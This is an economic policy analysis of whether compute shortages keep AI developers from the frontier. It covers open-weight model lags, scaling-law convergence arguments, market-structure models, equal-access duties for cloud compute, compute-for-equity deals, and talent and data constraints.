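If compute were decisive, developers with much less of it should be far behind. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Many developers with less compute release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. How far these models lag behind the best closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners, roughly indicates how much having less compute sets a developer back.

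The best open-weight models lag closed models by only a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each leading open-weight model's score on an index of general ability with the date a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights in November, and it will grow until a better open-weight model appears.

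Other estimates for general ability are similar. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, and its *Open-weight models* lists an earlier estimate, from October 2025, of about three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a person would need, and found a lag of about 4.4 months.

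Open-weight models are further behind on some specialised abilities. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested slightly older models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lag was about seven months on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

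The true lag may be longer than the headline figures. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Some open-weight developers may train their models to do well on well-known tests, which would explain the difference. Raschka also notes that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

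The comparison is also imperfect because some open-weight developers have plenty of compute. Amazon owns one of the world's largest fleets of AI chips, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind in Raschka's calculation, nearly twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon may have used only a little of its compute on Ergo, but its access to chips did not guarantee a model close to the best. Similarly, Epoch AI estimates, speculatively, that xAI's Grok 4 took more than seven times as much compute to train as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored slightly higher.

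### How a tenfold compute gap becomes a lag of a few months

Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of Anthropic's compute budget is spending what Anthropic spent about 20 months earlier.

But the follower can use today's algorithms, which do more with the same chips than those of 20 months ago. Researchers account for both chips and algorithms by measuring effective compute, the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year and that shared algorithmic progress makes compute 2.8 times as effective each year. Effective compute at the frontier then grows 14-fold a year (5 × 2.8), or tenfold in ten to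 eleven months. A developer with a tenth of the compute and equally good algorithms would therefore be less than a year behind.

To be only three months behind, the follower must also use its compute more efficiently than the leader does, by an amount that can be calculated from the same growth rate.

| Lag behind the leader | Gap in effective compute | Efficiency advantage needed with a tenth of the compute |
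|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.9 times | 5.2 times |
| 4 months | 2.4 times | 4.1 times |
| 6.5 months | 4.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 9 months | 7.2 times | 1.4 times |

A follower could plausibly have a four- or fivefold advantage. Epoch AI guesses that followers can narrow a tenfold gap severalfold, mainly by training on the outputs of stronger models (distillation), but probably can't close it. The table's figures are sensitive to the assumed growth rate. If effective compute at the frontier grew only fivefold a year, a three-month lag would mean a gap of 1.5 times, and the follower would need an advantage of nearly seven times.

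Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. Its speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as many. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index to GPT-5's 150, a difference well within the margin of error. At the rate Gundlach and colleagues assume, shared algorithmic progress over those months would account for only about a 1.6-fold reduction in training compute. Most of the saving must have come from elsewhere, unless the estimate for GPT-5 is far too high.

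Given these figures, whether the second premise holds depends on how one defines the frontier. If it includes every developer within six months of the leader, Moonshot already qualifies despite its shortage of compute. If it includes only developers within a few weeks of the leader, a tenfold disadvantage is probably too much to overcome. A follower also can't pass the leader by copying. It would need to make its own discoveries, and Epoch AI doubts that developers with little compute will make them faster than those with a lot.

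### Will the returns to compute shrink?

Gundlach and colleagues argue that a shortage of compute will matter less over time. They compare a leading developer whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000 on a training run. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so the meek developer's effective compute still grows almost fourfold a year.

The argument rests on a well-established pattern in how models learn to predict text. The prediction error, called the loss, falls as compute (C) rises, but it falls more and more slowly towards a limit:

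loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

More compute can shrink the first term almost to zero, but it can't reduce the loss below 1.7. At first the leader's advantage grows because its compute grows faster. Later its loss gets so close to 1.7 that more compute hardly helps, while the meek developer is still improving. With these numbers, the difference in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years it is about 0.09, even though the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much, and after twenty it is about 0.01.

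If this is right, equal access would help trailing developers catch up sooner, but they would eventually get close without it. Gundlach and colleagues found some support for this in the market, where the best models available at a fixed low price had been converging with the best models overall. But when they used parameter count as a rough proxy for training compute, the results were inconclusive, and the gap looked constant or even growing.

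They also acknowledged two limits to the argument. First, it assumes that models learn from a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning and artificial training data can teach a model things that aren't in that text, so the floor may not apply. Second, a tiny difference in ability can decide who wins a competition.

Some members of the same group developed these doubts into a reply, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). The paper proves that the gap must eventually close on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored from 0 to 100 percent, provided that more compute never makes the score worse. On many measures without a limit, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap never closes.

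Two models can score almost the same on a test of single steps even though one can finish tasks twice as long. Suppose that a task has many steps and that a model fails if it gets any of them wrong. A model with a 1 percent error rate per step scores 99 percent on the test and has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. A model with a 0.5 percent error rate scores 99.5 percent and has an even chance of finishing a task of about 138 steps. Under the scaling law that Fogelson and colleagues use, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute, so a developer with little compute would find it hard to close this gap.

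In Mozilla's figures, a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can, so even a short lag can matter on this measure. If that ratio holds while both improve, the difference in hours will keep growing. It may not hold, since Mozilla also found that the length of task open-weight models can complete was doubling every 3.9 months, against every 5.5 months for closed models.

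Fogelson and colleagues therefore expect convergence in some uses of AI and concentration in others. A hospital that needs a model to read forms accurately will eventually have many suppliers, but a company whose product has to beat its rivals' may always want the strongest model, even if the second-best is nearly as good. They also warn that the gap can widen for years before it closes, and that a leader can slow convergence by keeping its discoveries secret.

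The convergence argument is least helpful to a newcomer that wants to become a frontier developer, because its models must be close to the strongest of the day. A newcomer can reach today's level and still be behind if the leaders have moved on. But if the remaining gap hardly affects what people can do with the models, the leader's advantage would give it less power over everyone else.

AI systems that do AI research could strengthen the link between compute and leadership again. Epoch AI expects leading developers to use their larger fleets to run more of these systems and speed up their own research. The gap in ability could then widen even if the compute gap stayed the same. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could also pull ahead by using reinforcement learning directly on user feedback, but it treats the long-run gap as mainly a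 question of economics. Fogelson and colleagues also think much depends on revenue, because the leaders' compute can keep growing exponentially only if customers pay enough for each improvement. If customers stop paying enough, the compute gap itself may shrink.

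## At equal prices, how many developers could afford the frontier?

Even if a newcomer paid the same price for compute as its rivals, it would still have to find the money. With few or no customers, it would depend on investors to match the leaders' spending, which has grown enormously in a few years.

### What the leaders spend

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in May 2026 that the company expected to spend $50 billion on compute that year. It spent roughly $30 million in 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). OpenAI's sales do not cover its costs. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* that the company expects to bring in about $35 billion of revenue in 2026 and to burn $45 billion in cash, some 80 percent more than it had forecast.

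OpenAI's longer-term spending plans have also grown. In February it told investors that it would spend around $600 billion on compute by 2030. By July, a presentation for a computing deal put the figure at about $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The July figure includes infrastructure, so part of the increase may come from counting more kinds of spending. Partners would finance much of the construction.

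Anthropic spends less and has higher sales. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports from the prospectus for its stock-market flotation that it spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and had $11.6 billion in revenue. Two quarters earlier, its revenue was only about 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that it generated about $3.45 billion in free cash flow in the first half of 2026. A frontier developer can therefore cover its own costs, but Anthropic had to raise a huge amount of money before it could.

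Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it now earns. Forlini puts its commitments for compute and infrastructure at $542 billion to $567 billion, Tully at $630 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, at roughly $800 billion. These estimates probably cover different contracts. Tully reports that Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its IPO. The IPO in November raised $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), or more than $100 billion according to Dina.

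A newcomer would need less compute than OpenAI buys, because it would not have ChatGPT's users to serve. If OpenAI still used about half of its compute for research and development in 2026, as it had the year before, that half cost about $25 billion. This is a fairer measure of what a newcomer would need to match.

### What newcomers can raise

The French developer Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Samsung Electronics led the round and a European Commission fund co-led it, and describes it as the largest equity round in European technology. Mistral hopes to reach the frontier, and titled its announcement *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*.

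Mistral's funding round was worth roughly $3.5 billion, which would pay for less than four weeks of OpenAI's compute in 2026, or about seven weeks of its research compute. If Mistral spent the whole round on compute, leaving nothing for salaries, it could rent about 89,000 H100-equivalents for a year at the $4.50 an hour that Google agreed to pay SpaceX. That is 5 percent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

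Three well-known American newcomers each announced a funding round of about $2 billion in 2025: Reflection AI, Safe Superintelligence (co-founded by Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist) and Thinking Machines Lab (founded by Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's technology chief). They may have raised more since. Reflection's contract with SpaceX alone commits it to $6.3 billion, so it must have other money or expect to get it. But even a startup that raised $20 billion, ten times the size of these rounds, could pay for less than ten months of OpenAI's research compute.

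Few companies could plausibly spend $25 billion a year on research compute. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft can draw on profits from their other businesses. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both revenue and investors. All seven already own or rent compute on a huge scale. An equal-access duty might change what some of them pay, but it would not add another company to this group.

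Following the frontier looks more affordable than leading it. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025 and Anthropic about $6.7 billion, while MiniMax and Z.ai together spent less than about $700 million. Mistral's new funding is five times that. If Mistral used its compute as efficiently as the Chinese developers do, it could afford to stay within several months of the leaders for a while. But the cost of following rises as the frontier advances. If it grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on compute has, $700 million in 2025 would become about $11 billion in 2027.

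### What the rival's price is worth

A hypothetical newcomer has $2 billion to spend on compute. Its cloud provider charges it $5 per H100-equivalent hour but charges a favoured rival $4. At $5, the newcomer can buy 400 million hours. If a new law entitled it to the rival's price, it could buy 500 million hours, or 25 percent more.

The MIT estimate that each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a right answer gives a rough idea of how much this helps. A newcomer's model that would have scored 50 percent on the test now scores about 52 percent. Closing a tenfold gap in compute would raise the score to about 69 percent. The gain can also be expressed as time, assuming as in the previous section that effective compute at the frontier grows 14-fold a year.

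| Change in the newcomer's compute | Score, starting from 50 percent | Reduction in lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times, from getting the rival's price | 52 percent | 1 month |
| 2.3 times, from also getting Google's published discount for a three-year contract instead of paying full price | 57 percent | just under 4 months |
| 10 times | 69 percent | 10 to 11 months |

The middle row starts from a different point than the $5 example. It shows what would happen if a startup paying full price got Google's 56 percent discount without making the commitment, though a duty of equal terms would not require offering the discount that way.

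Even a month may be an overestimate for the simple case, because a provider that must charge everyone the same price does not have to choose the lower one. If it chose $4.50, the newcomer could buy only 11 percent more compute, and the rival would pay more than before.

Market-wide price changes can easily be larger than this. Epoch AI reported in May that GPU rental prices had risen by about 30 percent in 2026. If the hypothetical newcomer got the rival's $4 price and prices then rose by the same percentage, it would pay $5.20 and could buy only 385 million hours, fewer than before the law. Prices can also fall. By early December, the page for The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) carried a headline about unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. A newcomer that still had money to spend could gain more from a glut than from equal treatment.

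### How many firms a market can support

Investors with unlimited capital would still fund only as many frontier developers as they expected to be profitable. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that this number is small because of economies of scale. A developer pays a large fixed cost to create a model, a further cost to adapt each version to a customer, and a low cost each time someone uses it. A $10 billion development cost comes to $100 per user with 100 million users but $10 per user with a billion, so the developer with more users can charge less and still make money.

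Vipra and Korinek also find some economies of scope, since one company can make several models for different purposes more cheaply than several companies can. They conclude that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly and may end up with one producer or a handful. They expect fierce competition in the market for less capable models.

The economist John Sutton studied how costs of this kind limit the number of firms, most fully in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). A sunk cost is one that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market, such as the money spent training an AI model that nobody now wants. Sutton's simplest case uses the Cournot model, in which firms sell identical products and each decides how much to sell.

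Let S be the total amount customers spend, which stays the same whatever the price, and let F be the fixed cost of entering. If N equal firms enter, each takes revenue of S/N. Competition also squeezes their margins, so each keeps only 1/N of its revenue after paying its variable costs. A firm's profit before fixed costs is therefore S/N². New firms enter until this only just covers F, which gives:

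N = √(S/F)

If customers spend $25 billion and entry costs $1 billion, there is room for five firms, which is the square root of the ratio of spending to entry cost. Because of the square root, a fourfold cut in entry cost would only double the number of firms.

| Change | S/F | N | Firms that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Every firm's fixed cost falls by 20 percent | 31.25 | 5.6 | 5 |
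| Every firm's fixed cost falls by 31 percent | 36.2 | 6.0 | 6 |
| The market quadruples | 100 | 10.0 | 10 |
| The market and the fixed cost both quadruple | 25 | 5.0 | 5 |

The 20 percent fall equals a developer's saving when a 25 percent surcharge ends, since 1 divided by 1.25 is 0.8. Giving every firm that saving is more generous than an equal-access duty would be, because the favoured firms never paid the surcharge. Even with that saving, only five developers could afford the frontier.

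In the same model, the duty could determine whether a fifth firm enters once four are in the market. At equal prices, the fifth firm would earn $1 billion before fixed costs, exactly enough to cover them. If a cloud company charged it 25 percent more for the compute used in development, its fixed costs would rise to $1.25 billion and it would stay out.

A surcharge on the compute used to serve customers would hurt the fifth firm much more. If compute were its only variable cost, its market share would fall from 20 percent to about 5 percent, and its profit before fixed costs from $1 billion to about $60 million. The real effect would be smaller, because AI models are not identical and some customers would pay extra for the one they preferred. But the example shows that a cloud company could keep a viable competitor out of the market with a fairly small surcharge, and that a duty covering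 inference as well as training could allow that competitor to enter. The duty would not make a sixth firm viable, because even if it paid the same price for compute as everyone else, it would earn only $694 million against a fixed cost of $1 billion.

### When rivals compete on quality

In the simple case, a market that quadruples in size has room for twice as many firms. Sutton found that this does not always hold when firms compete by spending on quality. He had in mind advertising and research, which raise what customers will pay but cost the same however many customers there are.

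A larger market makes it more profitable to have the best product, so firms spend more on improving theirs, and rivals have to do the same or lose customers. The fixed cost of competing then rises with the market, and the extra revenue pays for more research instead of more firms. Sutton called these costs endogenous because competition among the firms determines them. The largest firms can keep a substantial share of the market however large it becomes.

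A simple version of this model shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that customers judge a product by its quality per dollar, and that the fixed cost rises as quality to the power β. With β equal to 3, for example, doubling the quality costs eight times as much. If firms spend on quality until another dollar would no longer pay for itself, and enter until profits only just cover the fixed cost, then:

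N + 1/N = 2 + β/2

Neither the size of the market nor the price of compute appears in the equation. If compute became 20 percent cheaper for everyone, each firm would spend as much as before and get a better model, and the number of firms would stay the same.

We can derive β from the coefficient of 0.79 if we assume that customers pay for AI in proportion to its odds of answering a multiple-choice question correctly. Doubling those odds takes about 7.5 times as much compute, which makes β about 2.9 and N about 3.1, so there is room for three firms. With the lower coefficient of 0.47 that the MIT researchers found for larger models, doubling the odds takes about 30 times as much compute, and there is room for four. Weaker returns to compute leave room for more firms because each has less reason to outspend the others. Customers don't actually pay for AI this way, so these numbers only illustrate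 how the mechanism works.

### How well does frontier AI fit?

The growth in spending fits the quality version of the model well. OpenAI's compute bill grew more than 1,600-fold between 2017 and 2026. Under its July plan, it would spend an average of about $171 billion a year on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, while it expects annual revenue to grow from about $36 billion to $350 billion. The leading developers also talk like the firms in Sutton's model. In Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*, Brockman suggested that if the leading labs keep improving quickly and at about the same pace, the one with the most compute will win. He has an interest in this view because OpenAI is asking investors to finance the race, but the belief alone is enough to drive up spending.

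Recent revenue also suggests that few developers could support themselves. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina, and Anthropic took in $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. Their combined revenue is about $107 billion at an annual rate. If the fixed cost of competing is the $25 billion a year that OpenAI may be spending on research compute, the Cournot formula gives two firms. If it is $11 billion, which is half of Anthropic's annualized second-quarter compute spending, the formula gives three. Including the sales of Google and others would raise these estimates of the number of firms, and including researchers' salaries would lower them.

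More than three companies compete at the frontier today partly because some of them do not need to break even yet. In the latest quarter Dina reports, OpenAI's operating loss was about $13.5 billion and Anthropic's was $567 million, both counting shares given to staff as an expense. Investors fund OpenAI's losses to secure a place in a market they expect to become much larger. Google and Meta can support their AI labs with advertising revenue for as long as their managers choose.

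In other respects the fit is poor. The cost of serving customers rises with use, so much of the growth in OpenAI's bill comes from variable rather than fixed costs. Vipra and Korinek wrote in 2023 that deploying a model cost very little compared with training it. That is much less true now that agents work for hours, which reduces the advantage of having the most users.

The quality model also assumes that every firm pays the same for a given level of quality, but a follower that learns from the leader pays much less. This leaves room for more developers just behind the frontier than the formulas suggest. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2026) goes further, arguing that models are becoming commodities as capabilities level off and open-weight models catch up, and that companies will gain market power from applications that businesses find hard to replace. Capabilities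 kept rising quickly through 2026, contrary to part of this argument. But if the paper is right about applications, a company could have great power over customers without making the strongest model, and counting frontier developers would miss it.

### Would assured access bring in more capital?

The calculations so far treat a newcomer's budget as fixed. A supporter of the equal-access duty could reply that the budget is small partly because access is uncertain. An investor may hesitate to put $2 billion into a company whose main supplier also competes with it and could raise prices or give the chips to someone else. If the law removed that risk, the newcomer could raise more money as well as buy more compute with each dollar.

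Anthropic's prospectus gives this some support. It warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute, compete with it and own shares in it, and that they could "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini reports. They may also learn about its business from what it buys. To depend on them less, Anthropic will lease data centres from other partners for $125.2 billion over five years under a new programme. It has also spent years building software that moves work among different companies' chips. It expects the programme to save money too, so independence is not the only reason for the spending. A startup has no such alternatives, so the same risk should worry its investors more.

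If investors think a startup has a 20 percent chance of becoming worth $20 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing, they will value it at $4 billion. If they also see a 25 percent chance that its cloud provider will ruin it, they will value it at $3 billion. A duty they fully trusted to prevent this would restore the other $1 billion, raising the startup's value by a third. If its funding rose in proportion, it could buy a third more compute, while ending the 25 percent surcharge would let it buy a quarter more. With both changes it could buy about 1.67 times as much compute, equivalent to just over two months of progress at the assumed rate.

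The risk of losing access could explain a tenfold shortage of capital only if investors thought there was a 90 percent chance that the provider would ruin the startup. That is hard to reconcile with the $141 billion that, by Mowshowitz's count, investors put into Anthropic before it went public, although it depended on competitors for nearly all its compute. Investors seem to worry much more about whether a developer will succeed than about who owns its chips. However, Anthropic is unusually strong, and its success does not show how many weaker companies failed to raise money because of their suppliers.

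A modest amount of extra money early on can sometimes let a developer train the model that attracts its first large customers, whose payments support the next round. A right to compute that investors trusted could therefore be worth more to such a company than the calculation suggests. Investors would trust it only if they expected a regulator to enforce it within months, since a startup could run out of money while waiting for a ruling.

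### Compute in exchange for shares

Developers without enough cash can also get compute by giving a cloud company shares. In return, the cloud company may provide credits to use its machines or invest cash that the developer agrees to spend on its cloud. FTC staff found that the three big partnerships they studied required the developers to spend a large part of the investment with the company that made it.

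A cloud company can often make a developer a better offer than an ordinary investor can, because it can pay for shares with compute credit. If it charges $4 for an hour of compute that costs it $2.50 to provide, a $1 billion credit costs it only $625 million, as long as the machines would otherwise stand idle. In a shortage, the credit costs it the full $1 billion, because it could have sold those hours. It may still want the shares, since it also gains a customer for years and some influence over a possible competitor.

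These deals have been an important source of capital for many developers. Vipra and Korinek reported in 2023 that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, Alphabet (Google's parent) in Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia in Inflection AI, and Nvidia and Oracle in Cohere. Suppliers are still financing their customers. Forlini reports that Anthropic could receive up to $42 billion in financing from the chip company Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

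OpenAI and Anthropic, the independent companies that have most challenged Google in frontier AI, both grew with money from cloud companies. A strict equal-terms rule could have made that funding harder to get. Microsoft might not have offered OpenAI its deal if it had been obliged to offer the same terms to every comparable developer. Ramzanali's proposed ban on free credits would also remove some of the cheapest compute available to very small startups.

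A more careful rule could separate the investment from the sale. Amazon could buy shares in a developer for cash, but the developer would pay Amazon's published price for compute and could buy from another provider instead. Cloud companies would have less reason to invest, so developers would probably raise somewhat less from them, but would be freer to choose where to spend it. The regulator would also have to monitor the price of the shares. If Amazon paid $1 billion for shares worth $800 million, it would be giving the developer a $200 million discount without changing the price of compute.

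The current deals also limit how far new developers disperse power. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that the growing need for compute leaves Amazon, Microsoft and Google best placed to win, because they profit from demand for their clouds whichever developer succeeds. They profit again when they own shares in the developers. A rule that reduced these investments might therefore leave fewer frontier developers, each less dependent on a cloud company.

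### What a bust would do

All of this assumes that investors keep financing AI. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust like the railway busts could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

American railways went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, according to Fortune (2026). Spending peaked in the early 1870s at $400 million a year, or nearly 5 percent of GDP. After the panic of 1873, investors such as J.P. Morgan reorganised and combined bankrupt lines. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* reports that seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track by the early 1900s. Spending on AI infrastructure is of a similar order as a share of GDP. Epoch AI estimated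 that it would approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3 percent of US GDP, although some of the money goes to other countries.

In a bust, the largest companies would have big advantages. They profit from advertising, software and online shopping, while OpenAI has to keep raising money. Dina reports that OpenAI has cut its current funding round to $20 billion, given investors more time to join and still not closed it. It has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. Anthropic has more cash, but by Tully's figures it cannot cancel about $441 billion of its infrastructure contracts. If its sales collapsed, it would owe much of that money for compute it no longer needed. The big cloud companies would suffer too, because their spending on data centres now takes up most of their operating profits.

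An equal-access duty would do little to prevent the mergers Wheeler fears. Compute would be cheap and plentiful in a bust, so providers would not have to choose which customers to serve first. A developer that could not pay its bills could lose its compute even on equal terms, and its cloud provider might take shares to settle the debt or buy the whole company. Competition authorities could block the purchase, but they would then need to find another buyer that could afford to keep the developer going.

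A newcomer that still had cash after a bust could do well, because the same budget would rent far more chips. Princeton CITP suggests that open-weight research could also survive a bust and support later innovation, much as abandoned infrastructure has after earlier booms. Anyone could still download and adapt the released models after their developers failed, but building a stronger model would again depend on finding an investor.

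## Would talent and data still hold new developers back?

Even if a newcomer could raise $25 billion a year for research compute, and a cloud company would sell it the chips on fair terms, the newcomer would still have to hire people who can train a frontier model and find the data to train it on. OpenAI recorded about $19 billion of R&D expenses in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and only about $8 billion of that paid for compute. Most of the other $11 billion presumably went to data and staff, including the shares OpenAI gives its employees. A newcomer trying to match that research would have had to pay more than half of the bill even if its chips had been free.

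### What researchers cost

Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, while those at the Chinese developer DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000. Even after adjusting for lower prices in China, the American salaries are worth about twice as much. A well-funded newcomer should still be able to afford them. A hundred junior scientists at $350,000 each would cost $35 million a year, less than 2 percent of a $2 billion funding round.

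People who have already led the training of a strong model are harder to hire, because they are few and the richest companies all want them. Meta started a costly hiring contest in 2025, after its Llama 4 models got a lukewarm reception. It spent about $15 billion on a deal with the data company Scale AI, largely to hire Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and then recruited researchers from competing labs. According to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026), Wang had advised Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that a lab doesn't need many people as long as they are very good. The Scale AI deal alone cost more than seven times as much as a typical large funding round for a new American lab that year.

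Senior researchers do leave big companies to start their own. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and later Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. Mistral's founders came from DeepMind and Meta, and Reflection's came from DeepMind. Of these five, only Anthropic has clearly reached the frontier. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, noted in October that the newest models from Mistral and Reflection were competing with Chinese models that were months old. Both companies have well-regarded researchers but only a small fraction of the leaders' compute. Compute, or the money to buy it, may well be what limits them, as the deconcentration argument requires.

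### Does talent attract compute, or compute talent?

A famous researcher can raise money for chips before having anything to sell, as the founders of Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab did. But the $2 billion or so that each company raised in 2025 would not fund a frontier developer for long. To raise much more, a founder usually needs a model that customers will pay for.

Compute also attracts researchers, because having more of it lets them test more of their ideas. Zuckerberg promised that Meta's new lab would have "by far the greatest compute per researcher". Epoch AI thinks the developers with the most compute probably also have the best researchers, and notes that academics often move to companies with more chips.

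A small lab can sometimes match the leaders on compute per researcher. OpenAI used roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents for R&D at the end of 2025. If it had 1,000 researchers, that was 900 each. Reflection's contract with SpaceX covers about 46,000 H100-equivalents, so a team of 50 using all of them for research would have 920 each. That team could offer a recruit as much compute as OpenAI could, but it could not run any experiment that needed 100,000 chips at once.

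In most of these cases, talent seems to come first, and compute then helps a lab keep its staff and hire more. OpenAI spent very little on compute in its early years, and Anthropic's founders started without a fleet of chips. Meta already had one of the world's largest fleets but still had to spend billions of dollars to assemble a strong team.

### Meta's year behind the frontier

At the end of 2024, Meta's AI lab had about 248,000 H100-equivalents, Anthropic had about 209,000 and xAI had about 203,000, by Epoch AI's central estimates. The estimates' ranges overlap, so Meta may not have been ahead, but it was clearly not short of chips by the standards of the time. It had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s to train frontier models. It trained the largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, on 32,000 of these chips but never released it. Anthropic's models were among the strongest available.

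Zuckerberg blames the way he organised the Llama team. According to 龙's article *扎克伯格谈Muse* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, he told an interviewer that he had set it up like the teams that build Instagram's recommendations or Meta's advertising systems, with hundreds or thousands of people working in parallel. He now thinks that training a language model takes a small group that works closely together.

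Meta rebuilt the team and in October 2026 released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. In *花数百亿美元赌AI，扎克伯格终于等到Meta的翻身仗？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) writes that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on a widely used index of general ability, close to the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53. Some early users were less impressed. One engineer spent $200 testing Muse Wonder on a game and a coding tool, and found it much worse than the frontier models he had used. On traditional benchmarks, Lambert places the new models behind only Opus 5.5 and level with the best from OpenAI and Google.

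In early 2025, Meta was probably held back mainly by the quality and organisation of its research team. Another 25 percent of compute is unlikely to have saved Llama 4. Meta's later recovery does not show that the new team alone was enough, because the company kept adding chips while it rebuilt. Its lab's compute quadrupled during 2025, and it then planned to raise its capital spending from $72.2 billion to between $130 billion and $145 billion in 2026. Zuckerberg credits the recovery to good researchers and plenty of compute for each of them, though he has an interest in saying that both expensive investments paid off.

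Meta, which could outbid almost anyone for staff, also took about 18 months to get from the Llama 4 disappointment to Muse Wonder. A newcomer that got its chips tomorrow would probably need at least as long, and the leaders would keep improving in the meantime.

Before the rebuild, Meta may have used extra compute to make up for weaker methods. A commenter on the forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* says this is a widely held view of both Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. If the view is right, compute can partly substitute for talent, but only for developers with a lot of chips.

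### Which data can a newcomer buy?

Public text is the easiest data to get. Anyone can download large collections of web pages and books, and a developer that wants more can gather it from the internet. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, points out that collecting and cleaning this text is expensive and can lead to lawsuits. The cost depends little on how many customers a developer has, so it is harder for a small developer to bear.

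Developers also license private collections, such as archives and databases, and pay experts to write or grade answers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists proprietary data from human experts as an important source of progress. A newcomer with money can buy much of this data, but the seller is sometimes a competitor. CSET reports that Microsoft raised the price of its Bing search data soon after announcing that it would put OpenAI's models into Bing. Shortly after the price increase, DuckDuckGo, which relied on that data, released an AI search product. An equal-access duty on data sellers would not have prevented the increase if every outside customer had to pay it.

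Developers need users to collect records of the questions people ask, the answers they reject and the corrections they make. CSET warns of a loop in which better data makes a better product, which attracts more users, who generate more data. Large companies can also draw on data from their other businesses. Google is building health tools with data from Fitbit, and Amazon is doing the same with data from its clinic chain, One Medical. When asked on a podcast whether Meta's huge stock of images and video gave it an advantage in training, Zuckerberg called it "very helpful" (Cheeky Pint, 2026, *Muse Wonder*). Wang added that a lot depended on what the lab chose to focus on.

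CSET recommends data portability, a right for users to take their records with them when they change services. A new developer would then get the records of people who switched to it, but it would have to attract them first. It could also buy a company that already has users. In 2026, for example, SpaceX acquired Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, and the two companies' teams now develop models together.

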